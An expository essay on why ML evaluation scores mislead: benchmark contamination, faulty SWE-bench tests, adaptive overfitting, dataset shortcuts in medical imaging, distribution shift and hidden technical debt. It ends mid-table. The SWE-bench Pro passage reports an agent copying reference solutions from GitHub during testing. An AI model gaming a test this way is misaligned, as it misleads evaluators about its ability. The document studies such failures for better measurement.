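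The most convincing evidence that a model was trained on test material is that it can be prompted to recite an answer it could hardly have worked out. Failure to recite is only weak evidence that the material was absent, since a different prompt might have succeeded.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores code

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) that the project's programmers later resolved by changing the code. That change is the reference fix. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change.

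Two groups of tests then grade the result. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the change has broken nothing else. The model isn't given the tests, and it gets credit only if every test passes. But programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not every valid one.

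OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

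| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task with narrow tests is to resolve an issue in pylint, a program that checks Python code. The solution must make one of pylint's tools read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

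The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Guo's work on ImageNet shows that this kind of selection picks out faulty items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts the figure to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Overly strict tests are probably rarer among those, since o3 usually passed them, but tests that accept wrong answers may be common. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites the SWE-ABS project, which wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. These tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading submissions, and all 30 changed rank.

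### Models that recite the fix

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their reference fixes word for word. Gemini gave the text of an issue and the exact fix, including line numbers, when prompted with only the problem's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples show that each model had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI gave no count, so it is unclear how much.

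Reciting a fix on request is different from using it to solve the problem. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine of the problems five times each, in separate sessions. On two of them, all five solutions were identical and closely matched the reference fix. They also fitted the project's files, which the model had not seen. On a third problem, where OpenAI had got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite code from the fix, the solutions varied. Song counts this as a false alarm and reports that a third of earlier contamination labels were wrong, but this figure represents one label out of three, and the study tested a later model than OpenAI did.

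### How contamination and faulty tests interact

Overly strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but these effects don't simply offset each other, because a model trained on the fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's output while working on the problem included the detail that Django had introduced edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2. A more skilled model without that information in its training data could easily have failed.

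*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured this kind of gap on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. In 25 of its 98 tasks, a test depends on a name or file path that the description neither states nor implies. Units of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names, but removing these tests left the overall ranking much the same.

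By September 2026, according to Kadam, the leading system had scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified. It failed 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found to be flawed. OpenAI had called those problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Either the system knew or guessed details that the issues leave out, or many of the flaws were less serious than the reviewers thought, but we can't determine which from the score.

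### Scores without the contaminated problems

Wu and colleagues tried to work out what earlier submissions would have scored on clean problems alone. Their method, BenchChecker, first tests whether a model has seen a project's code. It selects rare words that recur in the code but are hard to guess from context, gives the model the text before each word, and counts how often the model supplies the word. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability p₀ on each of n words, the probability of k or more successes is

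P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i words out of n. With p₀ = 0.1 and 20 words, six or more successes would happen by luck only 1.1% of the time. BenchChecker then looks at the project as it stood at the model's training cutoff. If the fix was still in the code, the problem counts as contaminated. On models with known training data, this method reached an AUC above 0.9 for SWE-bench Verified.

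The researchers applied it to 123 submissions made up to October 2025. Removing contaminated problems lowered the scores of the top ten by 5% to 12% of their original values. The leading system fell from 78.8% (394 of 500) to 74.7% (130 of 174). Part of this drop comes from difficulty rather than memory, because the clean problems are harder on average. About 14% of them would take a programmer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. At its usual rate for each level of difficulty, the leading system would have scored 76.3% on the clean problems, so the change in difficulty explains more than half of its drop.

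Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores on the one-to-four-hour problems fell by more than 20%, but only 21 to 25 of those problems are clean. The leading system went from 19 of 42 to 9 of 25, and the second figure has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The clean problems may also be unusual, since programmers later rewrote or removed the fixes for them. Older models lost far more overall. GPT-4, for example, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%. The researchers take this larger drop as a sign that newer models rely less on memory. These results do not cover the systems that came close to 97% in 2026.

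### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had found less contamination there, and no model had recited a complete fix. It withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found widespread faults in the tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In one task, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

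*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale AI's own repair of the benchmark. The team fixed or removed 480 tasks, 66% of the benchmark's tasks, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. In 223 of the 480, the team changed only the files that run the grading. Leaked solutions, contradictions, unstated requirements and weak tests account for 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark's tasks. When the team rewrote a flagged instruction, it accepted the change only after an engineer who had not seen the original task solved it from the new text.

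The researchers also found agents looking up answers during the test. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. It still solved only 237 of them after the researchers blocked the site. They cut off network access for all agents and graded every solution in a fresh copy of the project.

The best system then solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which confirms that nearly all of them are now solvable. However, the fixes were public before developers trained the models, so the models may have memorised them, and blocking network access does not remove what a model has memorised.

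### Possible and confirmed contamination

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues separated the opportunity for contamination from evidence that it had happened. They examined nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. For each, they asked whether the answers had been available for training, whether an agent could look them up during the test, and whether the testing software exposed them.

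They could not rule out any of these routes in any of the nine set-ups. This partly reflects poor records, because they had decided to rule out a route only if they had complete evidence. They confirmed incidents in four set-ups, all involving material exposed by the testing software or the agent's own set-up.

Yang and colleagues also tested for memorisation of SWE-bench Verified. They paired 100 of its problems with similar bug fixes from the same projects that were not in SWE-bench, then asked models to name the files that needed changing. GPT-4.1 found a correct file within three guesses on 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the comparison problems. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison problems were also public, and a model that had memorised both groups would show no gap.

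### Using one test set too often

A test can also lose its value if developers keep revising a model in response to its test scores, even when none of the test's items enter the training data. Roth's experiments showed the effect of choosing among ten set-ups by test score, but developers who combine what they learn from many scores can weaken the test more.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 200 sets of random answers. About 100 of them will score above 50%, by an average of 1.3 points. If they then combine those 100 sets by taking the majority answer to each question, the combined set will score about 60%, because each of the 100 agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance. On new questions, it would still be right only half the time. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting because later submissions depend on earlier scores.

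Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Developers never see the held-out data and get results only through a program, which calculates each result on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result, from which developers learn almost nothing new about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and together the two sources of noise make it hard to learn anything about a single example. Developers can request a very large number of results, as long as few of the requests draw on the budget.

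A test of the reusable held-out set used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, with 10,000 random inputs unrelated to the labels. The most promising inputs were chosen using both sets. With an ordinary held-out set, a classifier built on 500 of the inputs appeared to be about 63% accurate. With the reusable one, the estimate stayed close to the true accuracy of 50%. The noise added by the method hides small improvements, so the held-out set must be large.

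### The ImageNet replication

Researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images for years, which made ImageNet a good place to look for adaptive overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new photographs. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the old test images was probably not the cause, although some later papers cite the drop as proof that models had overfitted to them.

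Their main reason was that the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Luck in choosing models could not explain the drop either. At 75% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.19 points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points too high.

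Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked crowd workers whether each photograph showed its class, and matched the new images to the old by the share who said yes, called the selection frequency. When they instead chose the images with the highest selection frequencies, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original set.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in matching new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who recognise an image. With only about ten workers per image, the measured frequency is noisy. Suppose nine in ten workers would recognise a clear photograph and five in ten an unclear one, and that 80% of the old images but only 40% of the new candidates are clear. Among images that seven of ten workers recognised, 66% of the old ones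 are then clear, compared with 25% of the new ones. The two groups have the same measured frequency, but their average true frequencies are 0.76 and 0.60.

Engstrom and colleagues collected more judgements and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets of photographs. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) also found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants had repeatedly seen their scores on one part of the test data before the organisers ranked them on another.

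## Flaws that training and test sets share

A test score can be misleading even when every label is correct and no test item has leaked into training. The training and test sets usually come from the same collection process, so if a quirk of that process predicts the label, a model can rely on it and still score well. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the collected data but not in the situation the model is meant for.

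### A scanner mark that predicts the diagnosis

Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Half of the patients in the dataset have pneumonia, and the mark matches the diagnosis (present if ill, absent if healthy) in 95% of cases. Elsewhere it matches in 50% of cases, no better than chance. The appearance of the lungs indicates the correct diagnosis in 85% of cases everywhere.

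| What the model relies on | Accuracy on the hospital's test set | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The mark | 95% | 50% |
| The lungs | 85% | 85% |

Giving the model both clues doesn't help. If the clues err independently, then when they conflict, the mark is about 3.4 times as likely to be right as the other clue, since (0.95/0.05)/(0.85/0.15) ≈ 3.4. The model with the highest possible test accuracy therefore always follows the mark, and it also scores 95% at the hospital and 50% elsewhere.

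The test set contains evidence of the problem. In 5% of cases the mark and the diagnosis disagree, and the model that follows the mark gets all of these wrong. But a developer would think to score those cases separately only if they already suspected the mark.

### Telling datasets apart

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) was an early demonstration that image collections have such quirks. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Some datasets favoured city streets and others landscapes, but differences in subject matter explained only part of the result. When images from five datasets were cropped to show only cars, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.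 One dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros then trained programs on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. They scored car recognition by average precision, which measures how well a program ranks images with a car above images without one. The score averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they didn't. Both averages give the six test sets equal weight, so the gap does not come from some test sets being harder. Testing on other datasets lowered the score from 96.9% to 26.7% for the program trained on Caltech-101, but only from 35.2% to 32.6% for the one trained on PASCAL.

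*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the naming test on three much larger collections from the web, and a modern neural network was right 84.7% of the time, against 33% by chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that this accuracy has little to do with what the pictures show. Human experts scored 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, which suggests that the networks use a simple cue that people do not see. The images in the three collections originally had different sizes, and shrinking them to a common size leaves traces in the pixels. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance. Grouping may miss subtle differences in content, so this does not prove that the collections show the same things.

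A model that can recognise where an image came from does harm only if the source also predicts the label, as it often does in hospital data.

### Pneumonia inside and outside the training hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on NIH and Mount Sinai images, with no patient in both the training and test sets, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The pneumonia label was more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

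| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on images from the two hospitals together than on those from either one alone, because telling the hospitals apart also raises the score on the combined test. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

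The model's AUC in Indiana was no lower than at either training hospital alone, so the fall from 0.931 on the two hospitals combined to 0.815 in Indiana mainly shows that the combined score was too high. The study is usually read as showing that the model failed in Indiana. The Indiana figure is also uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the images there carried the pneumonia label.

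To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and was 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the two Indiana results overlap.

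Training on data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified every portable X-ray as taken in the emergency department or on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers took all their positive X-rays from one dataset and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues trained models the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospital systems. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, the models were half as accurate on those X-rays as on withheld images from the original source. The models relied on text markers and the patient's position, among other things. Physics World's *Machine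 learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training.

Models trained on a dataset from a single region also lost accuracy elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such a dataset to be safer. They thought few hospitals, if any, were using such models to diagnose patients.

Suppose the mark in the scanner example agrees with the diagnosis in 100% of cases. The collected data then contains no patient whose diagnosis contradicts the shortcut, so weighting or subdividing the data cannot separate the shortcut from the disease.

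### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the scanner example, the test favours the wrong model, but a test can also favour neither. If the lungs and the mark each indicated the right diagnosis in 95% of cases, a model that used only the lungs would score the same as one that used only the mark, and chance could decide which one training produced. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores. These models may behave differently in use.

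Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people whom each infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only this difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, the share of people infected at the peak is

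1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the standard test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the standard images were not reliably the best on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so the size of the effect depends on how the test images differ from the standard ones.

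Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the extra variation. The result of an outside test therefore applies only to the particular model tested, so developers need to repeat the test if they retrain the model, even on the same data.

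### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift means that the data in use differ from the data a model was trained and tested on. The probability of meeting an input x with label y can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input. Any of these parts can change, and the right response depends on which one does.

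| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | P(y \| x) | A hospital X-rays more bedridden patients |
| The class frequencies, P(y) | P(x \| y) | Pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same |
| The relation between them, P(y \| x) | Possibly P(x) | The scanner mark stops going with illness |

When only the distribution of inputs changes, developers can estimate the new error by weighting each old test example by P_new(x)/P_old(x), the probability of its input in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of patients who can stand and 70% of bedridden patients. Its accuracy is 86% if 20% of the patients are bedridden, and 74% if 80% are. This method needs old test examples of every kind of input, so it can't predict the error on images from a new type of camera.

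When only the class frequencies change, Bayes' rule corrects the model's probabilities. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the formula for a predicted risk r when the frequency of the disease goes from π to π*:

new risk = (π*/π)r/[(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

Pneumonia's frequency was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. An image with a 50% risk of pneumonia at the first frequency has a risk of only 2.3% at the second. Zech and colleagues set a cut-off at each hospital that caught 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the images that their Mount Sinai model flagged, 48% were labelled as pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. The difference in frequency alone would have reduced the figure from 48% to about 2%.

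When the relation between input and label changes, neither correction works. In the scanner example, the probability of illness given the mark falls from 95% to 50%, and detecting this requires new labels. A change in labelling rules also changes the relation. Mount Sinai labelled an image positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the same image could be positive there and negative at the NIH. Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change, and the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study differed in patients, disease frequency and labelling.

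### Do large pretrained models rely less on shortcuts?

Many developers now start from a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection. More varied data should weaken some shortcuts, because a mark that correlates with pneumonia at one hospital probably doesn't at many others.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether larger models and more training data reduce bias, using 194 models that match images with text. Their hardest test, UrbanCars, consists of artificial pictures of a city or country car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on whichever of the eight combinations it handles worst. This accuracy rose with the amount of training data (a rank correlation of 0.41) but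 had almost no relation to model size (0.05). Where models differed only in size, the larger ones scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, though the UrbanCars results varied widely.

The choice of training data also mattered. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Differences in model design may explain part of this gap, but models with matched designs also scored higher when trained on filtered data. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to UrbanCars accuracy. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

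The evidence from pathology, the study of tissue samples, is also mixed. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 pretrained networks in which those with more training data were more robust to differences between medical centres, but none was fully robust. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the networks' internal features predict the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same centre.

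However, a network can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from one pathology network's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

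Wider data also brings in shortcuts that people can't see. Cameras and image compression leave faint traces in the pixels that correlate with the subject of the image. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet's training images so that each class tended to have its own compression settings. As they strengthened this link, accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way and eventually fell on the original ones. They also found that released models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were more sensitive to such traces than those trained on the standard version. The link between class and compression is slightly stronger in the larger set.

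Models that accept both images and text can also take shortcuts by relying on the text. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that did not receive the X-rays answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the five systems that received both image and question. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered "yes".

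Stronger models can also answer questions about images without seeing the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians had agreed were impossible to answer without them, and models still scored well above the 20% expected by chance. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring 3.4% because it often declined to answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical questions for cues that could give away the answer, including the wording of the answers and text visible in the images. They caution that these cues do not mean models never use the images.

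### Testing at other sites

External validation tests a model on data from places that contributed no training data. It can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models and found that all did somewhat worse on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a larger review in which most models did worse, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

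A model's performance does not always fall on data from a new source. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital, and a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

A model that scores well on data from a new source may still rely on a shortcut, because the same shortcut may exist in data from every source. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs might do well on archived X-rays from any hospital. But Zech and colleagues point out that it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

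### Subgroups and altered test items

Results by subgroup can expose this kind of shortcut. Kina and Petersen trained a network on X-rays in which three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with one quarter of the others. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test images where the drain and the diagnosis agreed, but 0.23 where they disagreed, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test set had only 100 images. They had also kept only images on which another network was confident about the drain, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

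Counterfactual test items change only one part of the input to check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. When the new X-ray had the opposite finding, a system that read it correctly would change its answer. The four systems that clearly used the image changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers.

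The same method showed that two models with similar overall accuracy, LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%), behaved differently. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the finding was reversed and 13.6% when it stayed the same, so its answers varied with the image but not with the finding.

### Training for the worst group

Subgroups can also guide training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, but a method called Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

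minimise over f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f(x), y)

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g. In the scanner example, a model that follows the mark is wrong on every case where the mark and the diagnosis disagree, so this rule would favour the model that uses the lungs.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares Group DRO with two alternatives. One gives more weight to small groups. The other, Just Train Twice, gives more weight to examples an earlier model got wrong, and needs group labels only for validation. The table shows worst-group accuracy on two image tests and two text tests. The shortcuts in the image tests are the background behind a bird and the sex of a person.

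| Method | Waterbirds (type of bird) | CelebA (hair colour) | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | CivilComments (online comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

Group DRO is ahead on three of the four tests, but developers can use it only if they know which group each example belongs to. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested such remedies with little data and a strong shortcut that was also present in the validation set. Too few validation examples contradicted the shortcut for them to choose reliably between versions of a model. The most consistent remedy added copies of the training images, altered to break the link between the shortcut and the label.

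*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 shortcuts that affect large models combining images and text. Further training on artificial examples helped the models resist shortcuts not included in that training, but lowered their overall performance.

Kina and Petersen leave the network unchanged and adjust its predicted risks separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. Suppose 75% of the images with a drain and 25% of those without one show a collapsed lung. A predicted risk of 75% in the first group and one of 25% in the second then both become 50%, because neither reflects any evidence beyond the presence or absence of a drain. The adjustment raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images with either a drain or a collapsed lung but not both, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on images with both or neither. It requires knowing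 whether each new image shows a drain, so it works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

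## The hidden technical debt papers

The faults described so far are already in the data when developers train and test a model. Once the model is in use, it also depends on data that arrives later, often from programs that other teams maintain and change. In two papers from 2014 and 2015, engineers at Google describe how this dependence makes learned systems expensive to maintain. They treat the expense as technical debt, a metaphor from ordinary software.

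### The debt metaphor

Ward Cunningham coined the debt metaphor while working on WyCash, a financial program. His team kept reorganising code that already worked, and he had to explain why to his boss. A profile, Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*, quotes his 1992 report: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A team that releases a program early gets something useful sooner, but the code reflects only what the team understood at the time. Until the team rewrites the code to fit what it has learned since, every later change takes longer, and this extra work is the interest. If a shortcut saves ten working days but then adds one day of work a month, the time saved is gone after ten months.

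Programmers find much of this debt by reading code, as in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it goes live and can object to clumsy or duplicated code. In a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems also build up debt at the level of the whole system. Sculley, Holt and colleagues developed the argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

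Code review misses these debts because much of a learned system's behaviour depends on its data, so the behaviour can change when the code has not. In ordinary software, a programmer can specify what a component does, such as returning a customer's age in years, and colleagues can rely on that specification. People use machine learning for tasks they cannot specify this way, so they cannot guarantee how a model will respond when its inputs change.

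### Entanglement

Sculley and colleagues summarise entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. Training sets how much a model relies on each input based on how all the inputs vary together. Changing one input can therefore alter how the model uses the others.

A hospital's model might estimate a patient's temperature as a weighted average of readings from two thermometers. If their errors are independent and equally large, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the hospital then replaces the first thermometer with one whose errors are half as large, retraining changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, because the best weights are proportional to one divided by the variance of each thermometer's errors. The model now relies much less on the second thermometer, even though that thermometer hasn't changed. A fault in the first thermometer also does more damage, because a reading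 one degree too high raises the estimate by 0.8 degrees instead of 0.5.

CACE also covers training settings, the way developers sample the data, and almost any other choice. In an experiment with 50 copies of one network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that even the random seed can matter. Taken literally, though, CACE is an exaggeration. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, each weight depends only on how its own input relates to the target, so changing one input doesn't change the other weights.

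One remedy that Sculley and colleagues suggest is to train separate models and combine their outputs. They acknowledge that this creates entanglement of its own. If two models have error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

If two models each have a typical error of 1 and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their predictions has a typical error of 0.71. If one team then cuts its model's typical error to 0.9, but the new version's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the other model's, the typical error of the average rises to 0.82. Choosing better weights for the two models barely helps.

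The papers also suggest watching for changes in predictions separately for each country or type of customer, since an overall score can hide a large change in one group. This finds a problem only after someone has made the change that caused it.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied whether retraining is enough to prevent such damage. They define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes an upstream model better at its own task and a downstream model worse at its task, even after the downstream model has retrained on the new outputs. They divide the downstream model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible system, into three parts:

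excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error comes from information that the upstream model fails to pass on. A network may get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same internal description, which makes that description useless to a downstream model that identifies breeds. Approximation error rises when the improved outputs require a rule that the downstream model cannot represent, such as a curved boundary when it can draw only straight ones. Estimation error rises when the downstream model could represent the new rule but has too few examples to learn it, as in Wu and colleagues' illustration, where it has six.

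Wu and colleagues also report self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with stereo cameras. This is good evidence that entanglement can persist after retraining, but it does not show how often that happens. They note that upstream improvements often help downstream models too.

### Correction cascades

When a team needs a model for a slightly different problem, it may add a correction to an existing one. For example, suppose a company's model predicts 30 minutes for a type of city delivery that takes 35. A second team needs predictions for the suburbs, where the same delivery takes 45 minutes, so it trains a small model that adds 15 minutes to the city model's prediction. A third team covers the villages, where the delivery takes 55 minutes, by adding 10 minutes to the suburban prediction. When the city team fixes its model to predict 35 minutes,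 the suburban and village predictions each become five minutes too long.

| Area | True time | Prediction before the fix | Prediction after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
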